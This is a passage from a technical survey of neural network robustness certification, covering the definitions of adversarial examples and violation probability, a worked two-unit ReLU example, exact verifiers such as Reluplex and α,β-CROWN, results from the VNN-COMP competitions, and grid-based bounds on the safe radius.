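# Exact, approximate and statistical certification of neural network robustness

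## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate guarantees that small changes to a neural network's input will never, or only rarely, change its output. The guarantee rests on a mathematical proof or a statistical argument and covers a stated range of changes to a stated input. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are networks that assign one label from a fixed set to a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph.

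Testing alone cannot supply such a guarantee. The usual way to validate a network is to run it on many inputs and compare its outputs with the desired ones. But Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs. Some failures lie very close to inputs the network handles correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that for every image they tried, on several image classifiers, they could produce a near-identical version that the network misclassified. They named these inputs adversarial examples.

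### Scores, distances and perturbation sets

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on, from an input x, and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through a chain of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the verification literature this function is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and a certificate applies to the trained network.

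Suppose the network gives the original input x₀ the class k. The margin at another input x is the score of class k minus the highest score among the other classes, and while it stays positive the label stays k. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, cast the whole problem as a minimisation: find the smallest margin over all permitted inputs, and certify the network if that minimum lies above zero. The violation score s(x) is the margin with its sign reversed:

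s(x) = max over i ≠ k of (zᵢ(x) − zₖ(x)).

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses this form. An input violates the property when s(x) ≥ 0, so a tie between two classes counts as a violation.

The score can encode requirements other than a constant label. For a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, s(x) could be the amount by which the prediction exceeds a safe limit. Liu and colleagues give the general form, in which the output must lie in one set whenever the input lies in another.

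Defining a "small change" requires a measure of distance. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. In two dimensions, the points within a fixed distance of a centre form a square under L∞, a circle under L2 and a diamond under L1. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1 shifts by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1, but the L2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A certified radius therefore means little unless the certificate names the distance measure. Liu and colleagues explain that L∞ and L1 are common among verifiers because they lead to linear constraints.

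The perturbation set contains the inputs that a certificate covers, usually all points within a stated distance ε of x₀. A certificate gives no information about inputs outside this set, so a certificate for one photograph does not apply to another. An adversarial example is an input in the perturbation set at which s(x) ≥ 0. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress that the changes are small but "intentionally worst-case", found by deliberate search, unlike ordinary noise.

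Authors differ on which label the network's output at x must match. Li and colleagues use the true label of x₀, while Webb and colleagues use the label the network itself gave to x₀. Under the second convention, a certificate guarantees only that the network's label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, even if that label is wrong. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign across the whole set therefore still earns a valid certificate.

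### Existence, distance and probability

A robustness certificate may establish whether the perturbation set contains any violation (a yes or no), how far the nearest violation lies from x₀ (a distance), or how often violations occur when inputs are drawn at random (a number between 0 and 1). Methods that answer one of these questions often provide little information about the others.

Researchers took up the existence question first. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network that predicts one coordinate of an industrial robot arm from its six joint angles. They asked whether the prediction stays within fixed limits for every possible input. All the training data lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. Using their tool, they showed that the output goes beyond ±0.55 metres for some inputs and proved that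 it never goes beyond ±0.575 metres.

Later work stated the same kind of problem as one of satisfiability, the search for values that meet every constraint in a list. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes the network as constraints, adds the condition that the input violates the property, and uses a solver to look for a solution. SAT (satisfiable) means that a violating input exists, so the property fails. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

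The distance question concerns the maximum safe radius, the distance from x₀ to its nearest adversarial example:

maximum safe radius = min of ‖x − x₀‖ over all inputs x with s(x) ≥ 0.

Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the search for adversarial examples this way, as finding the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, but they solved it only approximately because the exact problem was too hard. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, give the definition its current name. They also explain why an adversarial example provides only an upper bound on the radius. An example at distance 0.3 proves that the radius is at most 0.3, but a nearer one may exist. A lower bound requires a proof that a whole ball around x₀ contains no violation.

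A network has no violations within distance ε exactly when its maximum safe radius exceeds ε, so a reliable yes-or-no procedure for the existence question can also bracket the radius when run at different values of ε. Katz and colleagues did this for a network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They tested several inputs at L∞ distances from 0.01 to 0.1, and the results for one input placed the radius between 0.025 and 0.05.

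The probability question entered the field as a criticism of the other two. Webb and colleagues object that a yes-or-no answer gives no idea of how robust a network is once a counterexample turns up, and that proving the absence of counterexamples takes too much computation on networks of practical size. (The computation needed has fallen since, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge.) Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a perfectly robust one, yet the manufacturer has to decide whether the network is safe enough to deploy, and most applications tolerate some risk. They argue that the maximum safe radius does not help much either, because it conveys little about how common adversarial examples are.

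Webb and colleagues propose measuring the violation probability, the probability that s(x) ≥ 0 when x is drawn from a stated input distribution p. A common choice of p is uniform over the perturbation set, which makes the violation probability the fraction of the set's volume that violates the property. Other choices can give more weight to the inputs that matter most. The distribution is part of the claim, because the same network can have a low violation probability under one p and a high one under another. They concede that where an effective adversary chooses the inputs, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than the prevalence of counterexamples.

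An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows that a network can misclassify inputs very close to the original even when random noise has a low probability of causing an error. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units. Changes tailored to the network, with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, caused a 100% error rate, while random noise of size 0.1 caused a 0% error rate. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

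The violation probability is easy to confuse with the adversarial frequency, which *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines as the share of original inputs, taken from the data distribution, whose maximum safe radius is at most ε. The adversarial frequency is the share of photographs that have at least one violation nearby, while the violation probability is the share of a single photograph's neighbourhood that consists of violations. A network could have an adversarial frequency of 100% even if the violation probability around each photograph were one in a billion.

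### An example network with known answers

On real networks nobody has all three answers to compare. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to solve completely by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ + h₂ − c,

where c is a fixed threshold. One can read it as a classifier with two classes, one with the constant score c and the other with the score h₁ + h₂. The original input is the origin, where h₁ + h₂ = 0 and the constant class wins for any positive c. The perturbation set is the whole square, which is also the set of points within L∞ distance 1 of the origin.

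Everything follows from the shape of h₁ + h₂. Where x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both units are active and the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Where |x₂| ≥ |x₁|, only one unit contributes and the sum is x₁ + |x₂|. In the remaining quarter of the square, where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, both units are zero. A single formula covers all the cases:

h₁ + h₂ = max(0, x₁ + |x₂|, 2x₁).

Since x₁ and |x₂| are at most 1, no term can exceed 2. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2 at (1, 0), so its maximum on the square is 2, and a violation exists exactly when c ≤ 2.

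The same argument on a smaller square gives the distance from the origin to the nearest violation. Within L∞ distance r of the origin, the largest value of h₁ + h₂ is 2r, so violations first appear at r = c/2. The radius is the same for L2 and L1, because these distances are never smaller than the L∞ distance and all three are equal at the violating point (c/2, 0). They are equal there because the point differs from the origin in only one coordinate.

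The violation probability under a uniform distribution is an area divided by 4, the area of the square. Take c between 1 and 2 and write t = 2 − c. A point violates the property if x₁ ≥ c/2 or if x₁ + |x₂| ≥ c. The condition x₁ ≥ c/2 describes a vertical strip along the right-hand side of the square, with width t/2 and height 2, so its area is t. To the left of the strip, the condition x₁ + |x₂| ≥ c adds two right-angled triangles, one against the top side and one against the bottom. Each has two legs of length t/2 and hence area t²/8. Adding up,

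violation probability = (t + t²/4) / 4.

Three values of c give three networks that differ only in one constant.

| Threshold c | Largest s on the square | Does a violation exist? | Maximum safe radius (L∞) | Violation probability (uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | No | None within the square | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.0525 |
| 1.9996 | 0.0004 | Yes | 0.9998 | about 0.0001 |

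Violations exist in both the network with c = 1.8 and the one with c = 1.9996, but they are some 525 times more common in the first. The radii differ by about a tenth. Whether the two networks should be treated differently depends on where their inputs come from. Random inputs would rarely cause a violation in the second network, but an attacker who could move x₁ all the way to 1 would cause one in both.

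At the boundary value c = 2, violations exist along the whole right-hand side of the square, where x₁ = 1 and s = 0. Their probability is exactly zero because a line has no area. A violation probability of zero therefore does not imply the absence of violations, although the converse holds. Webb and colleagues equate a violation probability of zero with the classical notion of a verified network, but they also acknowledge that counterexamples may occupy a set of probability zero.

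### Found, not found, and what each outcome proves

Liu and colleagues list three results that a verifier can return: the property holds, an input violates it, or the answer is unknown. A method is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses similar definitions, in which a sound algorithm is right whenever it predicts that a property is true, and a complete one predicts that every true property is true. Either quality is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that always returned "holds" would meet the 2025 definition of completeness. Exact verification is both sound and complete for the mathematical model of the network.

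A counterexample proves a violation regardless of how it was found, because anyone can run the network on the input, compute s(x) and check the sign. This holds only if the counterexample is an actual input to the original network. Some verifiers analyse a simplified version whose possible outputs include all those of the original and some extra ones, so a violation found there may be spurious. Pulina and Tacchella's tool therefore tested each candidate on the original network and refined the simplification whenever the candidate did not violate the property.

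The meaning of "none found" depends on the verifier. If an exact verifier returns it for the network with c = 2.5, this proves that there is no violation anywhere in the square. If a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify a network, Li and colleagues note that the network may have a violation or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. For example, a method that bounded h₁ and h₂ separately would get 2 for each and 4 for their sum, so it would fail to certify the network with c = 2.5 even though that network is safe.

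If the tool is an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples without any guarantee of finding them, then an empty result shows only that this search failed. Bastani and colleagues showed how misleading such a result can be by retraining a digit classifier on adversarial examples found by one search algorithm. The network's robustness improved when measured with the same algorithm, but not when measured with a second, more accurate one.

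Checking a finite grid of points leaves open whether the network is robust between them. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, systematically explore the region around an input. Katz and colleagues object that where this method relies on a finite set of points, finding no counterexample establishes robustness only if those points correctly represent the infinite region. Wu and colleagues cover the gaps by assuming a limit on how fast the network's output can change between neighbouring points.

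Random sampling yields a statistical statement. For c = 1.9996, a thousand uniform random points would include no violations about nine times in ten, so finding none in a sample of that size cannot show that the network is safe. It can support an upper limit on the violation probability, at a stated confidence level. The confidence level is the minimum rate at which the procedure gives a correct limit over repeated use.

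Certificates often include both a violation probability, which describes the network under a given input distribution, and a confidence level, which describes how reliably the random procedure gives a correct result. Li and colleagues use "probabilistic verification" for methods whose claim covers every input in the perturbation set and in which only the procedure is random. If an adversarial example exists, such a method must refuse the certificate with a probability such as 99.9%. The sampling method of Webb and colleagues supports a weaker claim, since it allows some violations even when the procedure gives a correct result. For the network with c = 1.9996, the claim "violation probability below 0.001, at 99% confidence" would be true even though every point on the right-hand side of the square is a violation.

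## Exact verification: procedure and cost

An exact verifier determines whether a perturbation set contains any violation. Most current tools first write the property as a list of constraints, then search for a counterexample, then compute guaranteed bounds on the violation score s, and finally split the problem into cases if the bounds are inconclusive. Each step usually takes more computation than the one before it, and the tool stops as soon as a step gives an answer.

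### Stating the property and looking for a violation

The constraints describe a violation, so the property holds if no values satisfy them all. For the example network with c = 2.5, they are −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5 and the two equations that define h₁ and h₂. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such properties, follows this convention (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For a classifier with ten labels, the file lists nine ways to violate the property, one for each wrong label the classifier could output, and a proof must exclude all nine.

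When the VNN-LIB format cannot express a property, users can build part of the property into the network. For example, one benchmark in the competition uses networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. Checking a prediction against physical limits requires sines and cosines, which the older version of VNN-LIB lacked, so the benchmark's proposers added the calculation to the network as extra layers.

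A common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the perturbation set, takes a short step in the direction in which s rises fastest, moves any coordinate that has left the set back to the edge, and repeats. In the example network, a search from (0.1, 0) moves along the x₁ axis to (1, 0), where h₁ + h₂ has its maximum of 2. For c = 1.9996, this search finds a violation within a few steps, although a thousand random points would usually miss it. For c = 2.5, it ends at s = −0.5 without finding a violation. A search from (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both units are zero around that point and s is flat. Users therefore restart PGD from many points. One image benchmark used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove images with easily found adversarial examples.

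### Bounds that hold for every input

When the search fails, the tool tries to prove that s stays below zero. Bound propagation computes upper and lower limits on each layer's values from those of the layer before. Its simplest form uses intervals. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit is at most 2 and their sum is at most 4, which is too high to prove safety for c = 2.5. The bound is twice the true maximum because it adds two values that cannot occur together. The unit h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h₂ only at (1, −1).

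Linear bounds preserve some of the connection between units. Let a be the input to a ReLU, with guaranteed limits l ≤ a ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the unit always outputs a, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. Such a unit is stable, and its behaviour is already linear. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable and its graph has a bend at zero. A linear relaxation replaces the bent graph with the triangle that encloses it:

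h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper edge of the triangle is h ≤ a/2 + 1. Adding the edges for both units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. This still does not prove safety for c = 2.5. The relaxation reaches 3 at the point (1, 0), where it allows both units to equal 1.5. Running the network at that point gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 and s = −0.5, so the apparent violation is spurious.

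A tool that stopped here would be sound but incomplete. For c = 3.5, the bound of 3 proves that s is negative on the whole square, and a longer computation would not give a better certificate. For 2 < c ≤ 3, the network is safe but the relaxation cannot prove it.

### Splitting into linear cases

A ReLU has two linear cases, h = a when a ≥ 0 and h = 0 when a ≤ 0. Fixing the case for an unstable unit removes the triangle and all the slack it introduced. Branch and bound fixes one unit at a time, computes a new bound for each of the two cases, and splits further only where the bound is still too high. For c = 2.5, it closes a case once the bound on h₁ + h₂ falls below 2.5.

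| Part of the square | What is known of the units | Bound on h₁ + h₂ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | Both unstable | 3 | Split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | h₁ = 0 | 2 | Closed |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 3 | Split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = 0 | 2 | Closed |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ | 2 | Closed |

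Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3 because the relaxation allows h₂ = 1 at (1, 1), although its true value there is 0. The split on x₁ − x₂ removes this error. The three closed cases cover the whole square, so the network with c = 2.5 is safe.

For ReLU networks, the procedure always ends. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and once every unit's case is fixed, the network is linear and a solver can compute its exact maximum. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid can't be split into finitely many linear cases. The developers of the verifier PyRAT therefore claimed completeness only for ReLU-based networks in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

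Mixed-integer programming, an established technique for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, handles the same two cases with a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 the constraints force h = a, and with δ = 0 they force h = 0. Stable units need no switch. A solver maximises s over the inputs and the switches together. It usually begins by allowing fractional switches, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation. At (1, 0) in the example, both switches equal 3/4, both units equal 1.5, and the sum is 3. The solver then forces switches to 0 or 1, which splits the problem into cases. Good limits on a matter here too, because with only the looser limits −4 and 4 for each unit, the first bound would be 5 instead of 3.

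Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues introduced, postpones the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that an ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU as an either-or statement and may end up running the simplex method for every combination of active and inactive units.

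Reluplex instead starts by ignoring the link between each ReLU's input and output. For c = 2.5, it could begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5, which satisfies every linear constraint even though both units should output zero. It then repairs these mismatches one by one. As it does so, it derives tighter limits on the variables, which often show that a unit can only be active or can only be inactive. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the Reluplex developers, credits this with greatly reducing the number of splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that some splits may still be necessary to guarantee that the algorithm finishes.

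Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so listing every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues reported proofs for networks ten times larger than any verified by earlier methods.

### Why no method is fast on every network

*Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* also points out that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems have no known algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all.

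The hardness proof encodes the 3-SAT problem as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions of which at least one must hold, such as "A or B or not C". The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. A single ReLU can check a clause. For "A or B or not C", the unit ReLU(x_C − x_A − x_B) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, provided that all inputs are 0 or 1. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these units, so for such inputs y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds.

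The network must also exclude inputs such as 0.5. Let y₂ be the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Then the formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Edoardo Manino contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have solutions. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools decided all 100 correctly in 2026.

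### α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

The α stands for adjustable slopes in the relaxation. The triangle has a single upper line, but any line h = αa with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. The tool adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. This would not help in the example, because s increases with both units and its upper bound therefore depends only on the upper lines.

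The β part of β-CROWN handles the splits. The case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 fixes a unit and also excludes half of the square, and β-CROWN includes this restriction when it propagates bounds.

The tool can also add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every real input satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds everywhere on the square, whereas the relaxation allows h₁ + h₂ to reach x₁ + 2. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to 2, which proves safety for c = 2.5 without splitting. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the problem and the tightened limits on each unit to a mixed-integer solver.

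NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is closer to Reluplex in design. It treats the state of each ReLU, active or inactive, as a true-or-false variable and searches over these variables with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. It uses bounds on the network to check whether a partial choice of states can still contain a violation. If it cannot, the solver adds a constraint that rules out the combination responsible. In the example with c = 2.5, it could derive after one step that any violation requires the first unit to be active. The developers say that NeuralSAT needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. It ranked second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when the organisers marked 94 of its results as incorrect.

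### The competition's rules

VNN-COMP began in 2020 and provides the broadest comparison of what verifiers can decide. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Each benchmark is limited to six hours in total, so one with 100 instances can allow 3.6 minutes for each. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with or without a GPU.

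A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others receive proportional scores, so every benchmark counts equally regardless of its size. Faster correct answers earn no extra points.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on that input to check it. They have no comparable check for proofs, although both competition reports list machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

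A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track otherwise. The 2025 competition had 7 ranked tools, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. In 2026 there were 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July.

### What the tools decided

In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of 2,699 instances (1,493 proofs and 1,082 violations) and left 124 undecided. In 2026, it decided 3,164 of 3,373 (1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations) and left 208 undecided. The organisers judged its result on the remaining instance incorrect.

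The table gives its results on twelve benchmarks, ordered by the number of parameters (the weights and constants set by training) in each benchmark's largest network. The result columns list instances proved, violated and undecided.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 68 / 12 / 0 | 68 / 12 / 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 / 647 / 0 | 418 / 662 / 0 |
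| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 / 131 / 27 | 25 / 127 / 28 |
| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 / 43 / 2 | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
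| MetaRoom (images, camera motion) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 93 / 6 / 1 |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 20 / 12 / 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 / 12 / 0 | 8 / 12 / 1 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |

Small differences between the years mean little, because many benchmarks draw their instances at random, and the split between proofs and violations changed even where the tool decided every instance. The largest change in the table is the gain of 31 instances on CIFAR-100.

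The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that basic linear bound propagation could already verify. The ViT benchmark also excludes images on which PGD found an adversarial example. The share of undecided instances would therefore be lower among ordinary test images than in the table.

Some of the proofs counted in the competition are not exact. SobolBox reports a property as true after sampling outputs, a method its developer describes as unsound, and NNV includes a conformal-prediction method with only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all violated instances, so it would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT's count needs independent confirmation.

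A 2026 entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline that runs PGD, then linear bound propagation with and without optimised slopes, and never branches. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Part of the gap comes from the removal of easy images and from SuperSimple's machine, which had no GPU. The pattern is still plausible, because a search can find a violation without branching, while a proof must cover the whole perturbation set. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found 33 violations, the same number as α,β-CROWN, but proved nothing. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it decided 149 of 150 instances without branching.

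An instance that times out in one tool may still be solvable by another. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, found that the best verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly well on one category of networks, but each solved many instances that the other could not. Someone who needs to certify a particular network therefore has reason to try several tools.

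The choice of tools has also widened. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108 decided instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

### The limits of size and perturbation

The largest network in either competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 VGG-16 instances in both years, under time limits that averaged 20 minutes. The properties cover changes to as little as a single pixel and as much as all 150,528 input values. Neither competition report gives the size of these changes, so the result does not show that a network this large is robust to changes of any particular size.

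The effect of perturbation size is better known for smaller classifiers. Kaulen trained six networks to be easier to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The perturbation sets were L∞ balls. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its standard radii are 2/255 and 8/255, where 1 is the full range of brightness. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. "Certified" in the table means the share of images that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust.

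| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

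Exact verification can certify robustness at a radius of 8/255, but only for about a third of the images and on networks that misclassify more than 40% of images. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out without a result. At 1,000 seconds each, the timed-out runs would take about 35 days on one machine.

### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The ViT networks have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances undecided. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275 parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 of its instances, but no other tool proved any of them.

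The number of unstable ReLUs affects difficulty more directly, since only these need splitting. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University created a benchmark, Relusplitter, that isolates this effect. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. For example, a unit whose input a always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs a. The expression 2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a) gives the same output but uses two unstable units. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left 49 of the benchmark's 220 instances undecided, even though the original networks came from older benchmarks. In 2026, it decided all 120 instances in a new set.

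A tool can also split the perturbation set itself, which is why the number of inputs matters. In the example, the square can be cut into five horizontal strips, each 0.4 high. Within a strip of height w, interval bounds give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 + w, which is 2.4, and this proves safety for c = 2.5 without fixing the state of any ReLU. This takes little computation with two inputs, but cutting each of 3,072 inputs in two would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. The small number of inputs also helps to explain why α,β-CROWN could decide every TLL instance, since these networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. In 2026, all but 9 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to decide correctly came from image classifiers with at least 784 inputs.

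Verification takes more work when the safety margin is narrow. For c = 2.01, it would need more than 200 strips, each less than 0.01 high. Splitting on the ReLUs still requires closing only three cases, because it gives the exact maximum of 2. No tool can split every unstable unit in a large network, so a small margin there requires many more splits to bring the bounds below the threshold.

The type of nonlinear function also affects how hard a network is to verify. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. This involves multiplications and exponentials as well as ReLUs, and the proposers had to shrink the networks considerably to make verification feasible. The traffic-sign networks use a sign function that outputs only −1 or 1, and no tool proved any of their 45 instances in either year.

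The difficulty also depends on how the network was trained. In Kaulen's experiment, the CIFAR-10 networks timed out far less often at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255, even though a larger perturbation set normally loosens the bounds and makes proofs harder. Kaulen trained each network for the radius at which he tested it, using a method that penalises loose interval bounds, and training for a larger radius probably leaves fewer unstable units. The networks trained for 8/255 were also less accurate, at about 57% compared with 84% for those trained for 2/255. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

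## Bounding the distance to the nearest adversarial example with a grid and a game search

An exact verifier can bracket the maximum safe radius by answering the yes-or-no question at several distances, but each answer may take a long time on a large network. Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, estimates the radius directly by searching a finite grid of inputs for the nearest violation. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's scores can change, accounts for the inputs between the grid points. DeepGame tightens an upper and a lower bound on the radius for as long as it runs. It only needs to run the network, not analyse individual ReLUs.

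### A finite grid in place of a continuous set

The grid contains x₀ and every input in the perturbation set that differs from x₀ by a whole multiple of a spacing τ in each coordinate. Any other input lies within τ/2 of a grid point in each coordinate. With n inputs and the Lq distance, it therefore lies within

ρ = ½(n·τ^q)^(1/q)

of that grid point. Wu and colleagues write this covering radius as ½d(k, τ), where k stands for the distance measure. It equals nτ/2 for L1, √n·τ/2 for L2 and τ/2 for L∞. On a 784-pixel image with τ = 0.01, the three values are 3.92, 0.14 and 0.005.

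Balls of radius ρ around the grid points cover the whole perturbation set if the grid spacing fits the set. On the square of the example network, τ = 0.6 would put the outermost grid points at ±0.6, and their balls would reach only to ±0.9, short of the square's edge. Wu (2020) restates the method in the doctoral thesis *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* and claims that the balls cover the set for every spacing, overlooking this case. Adding a ring of grid points just outside the square would close the gap.

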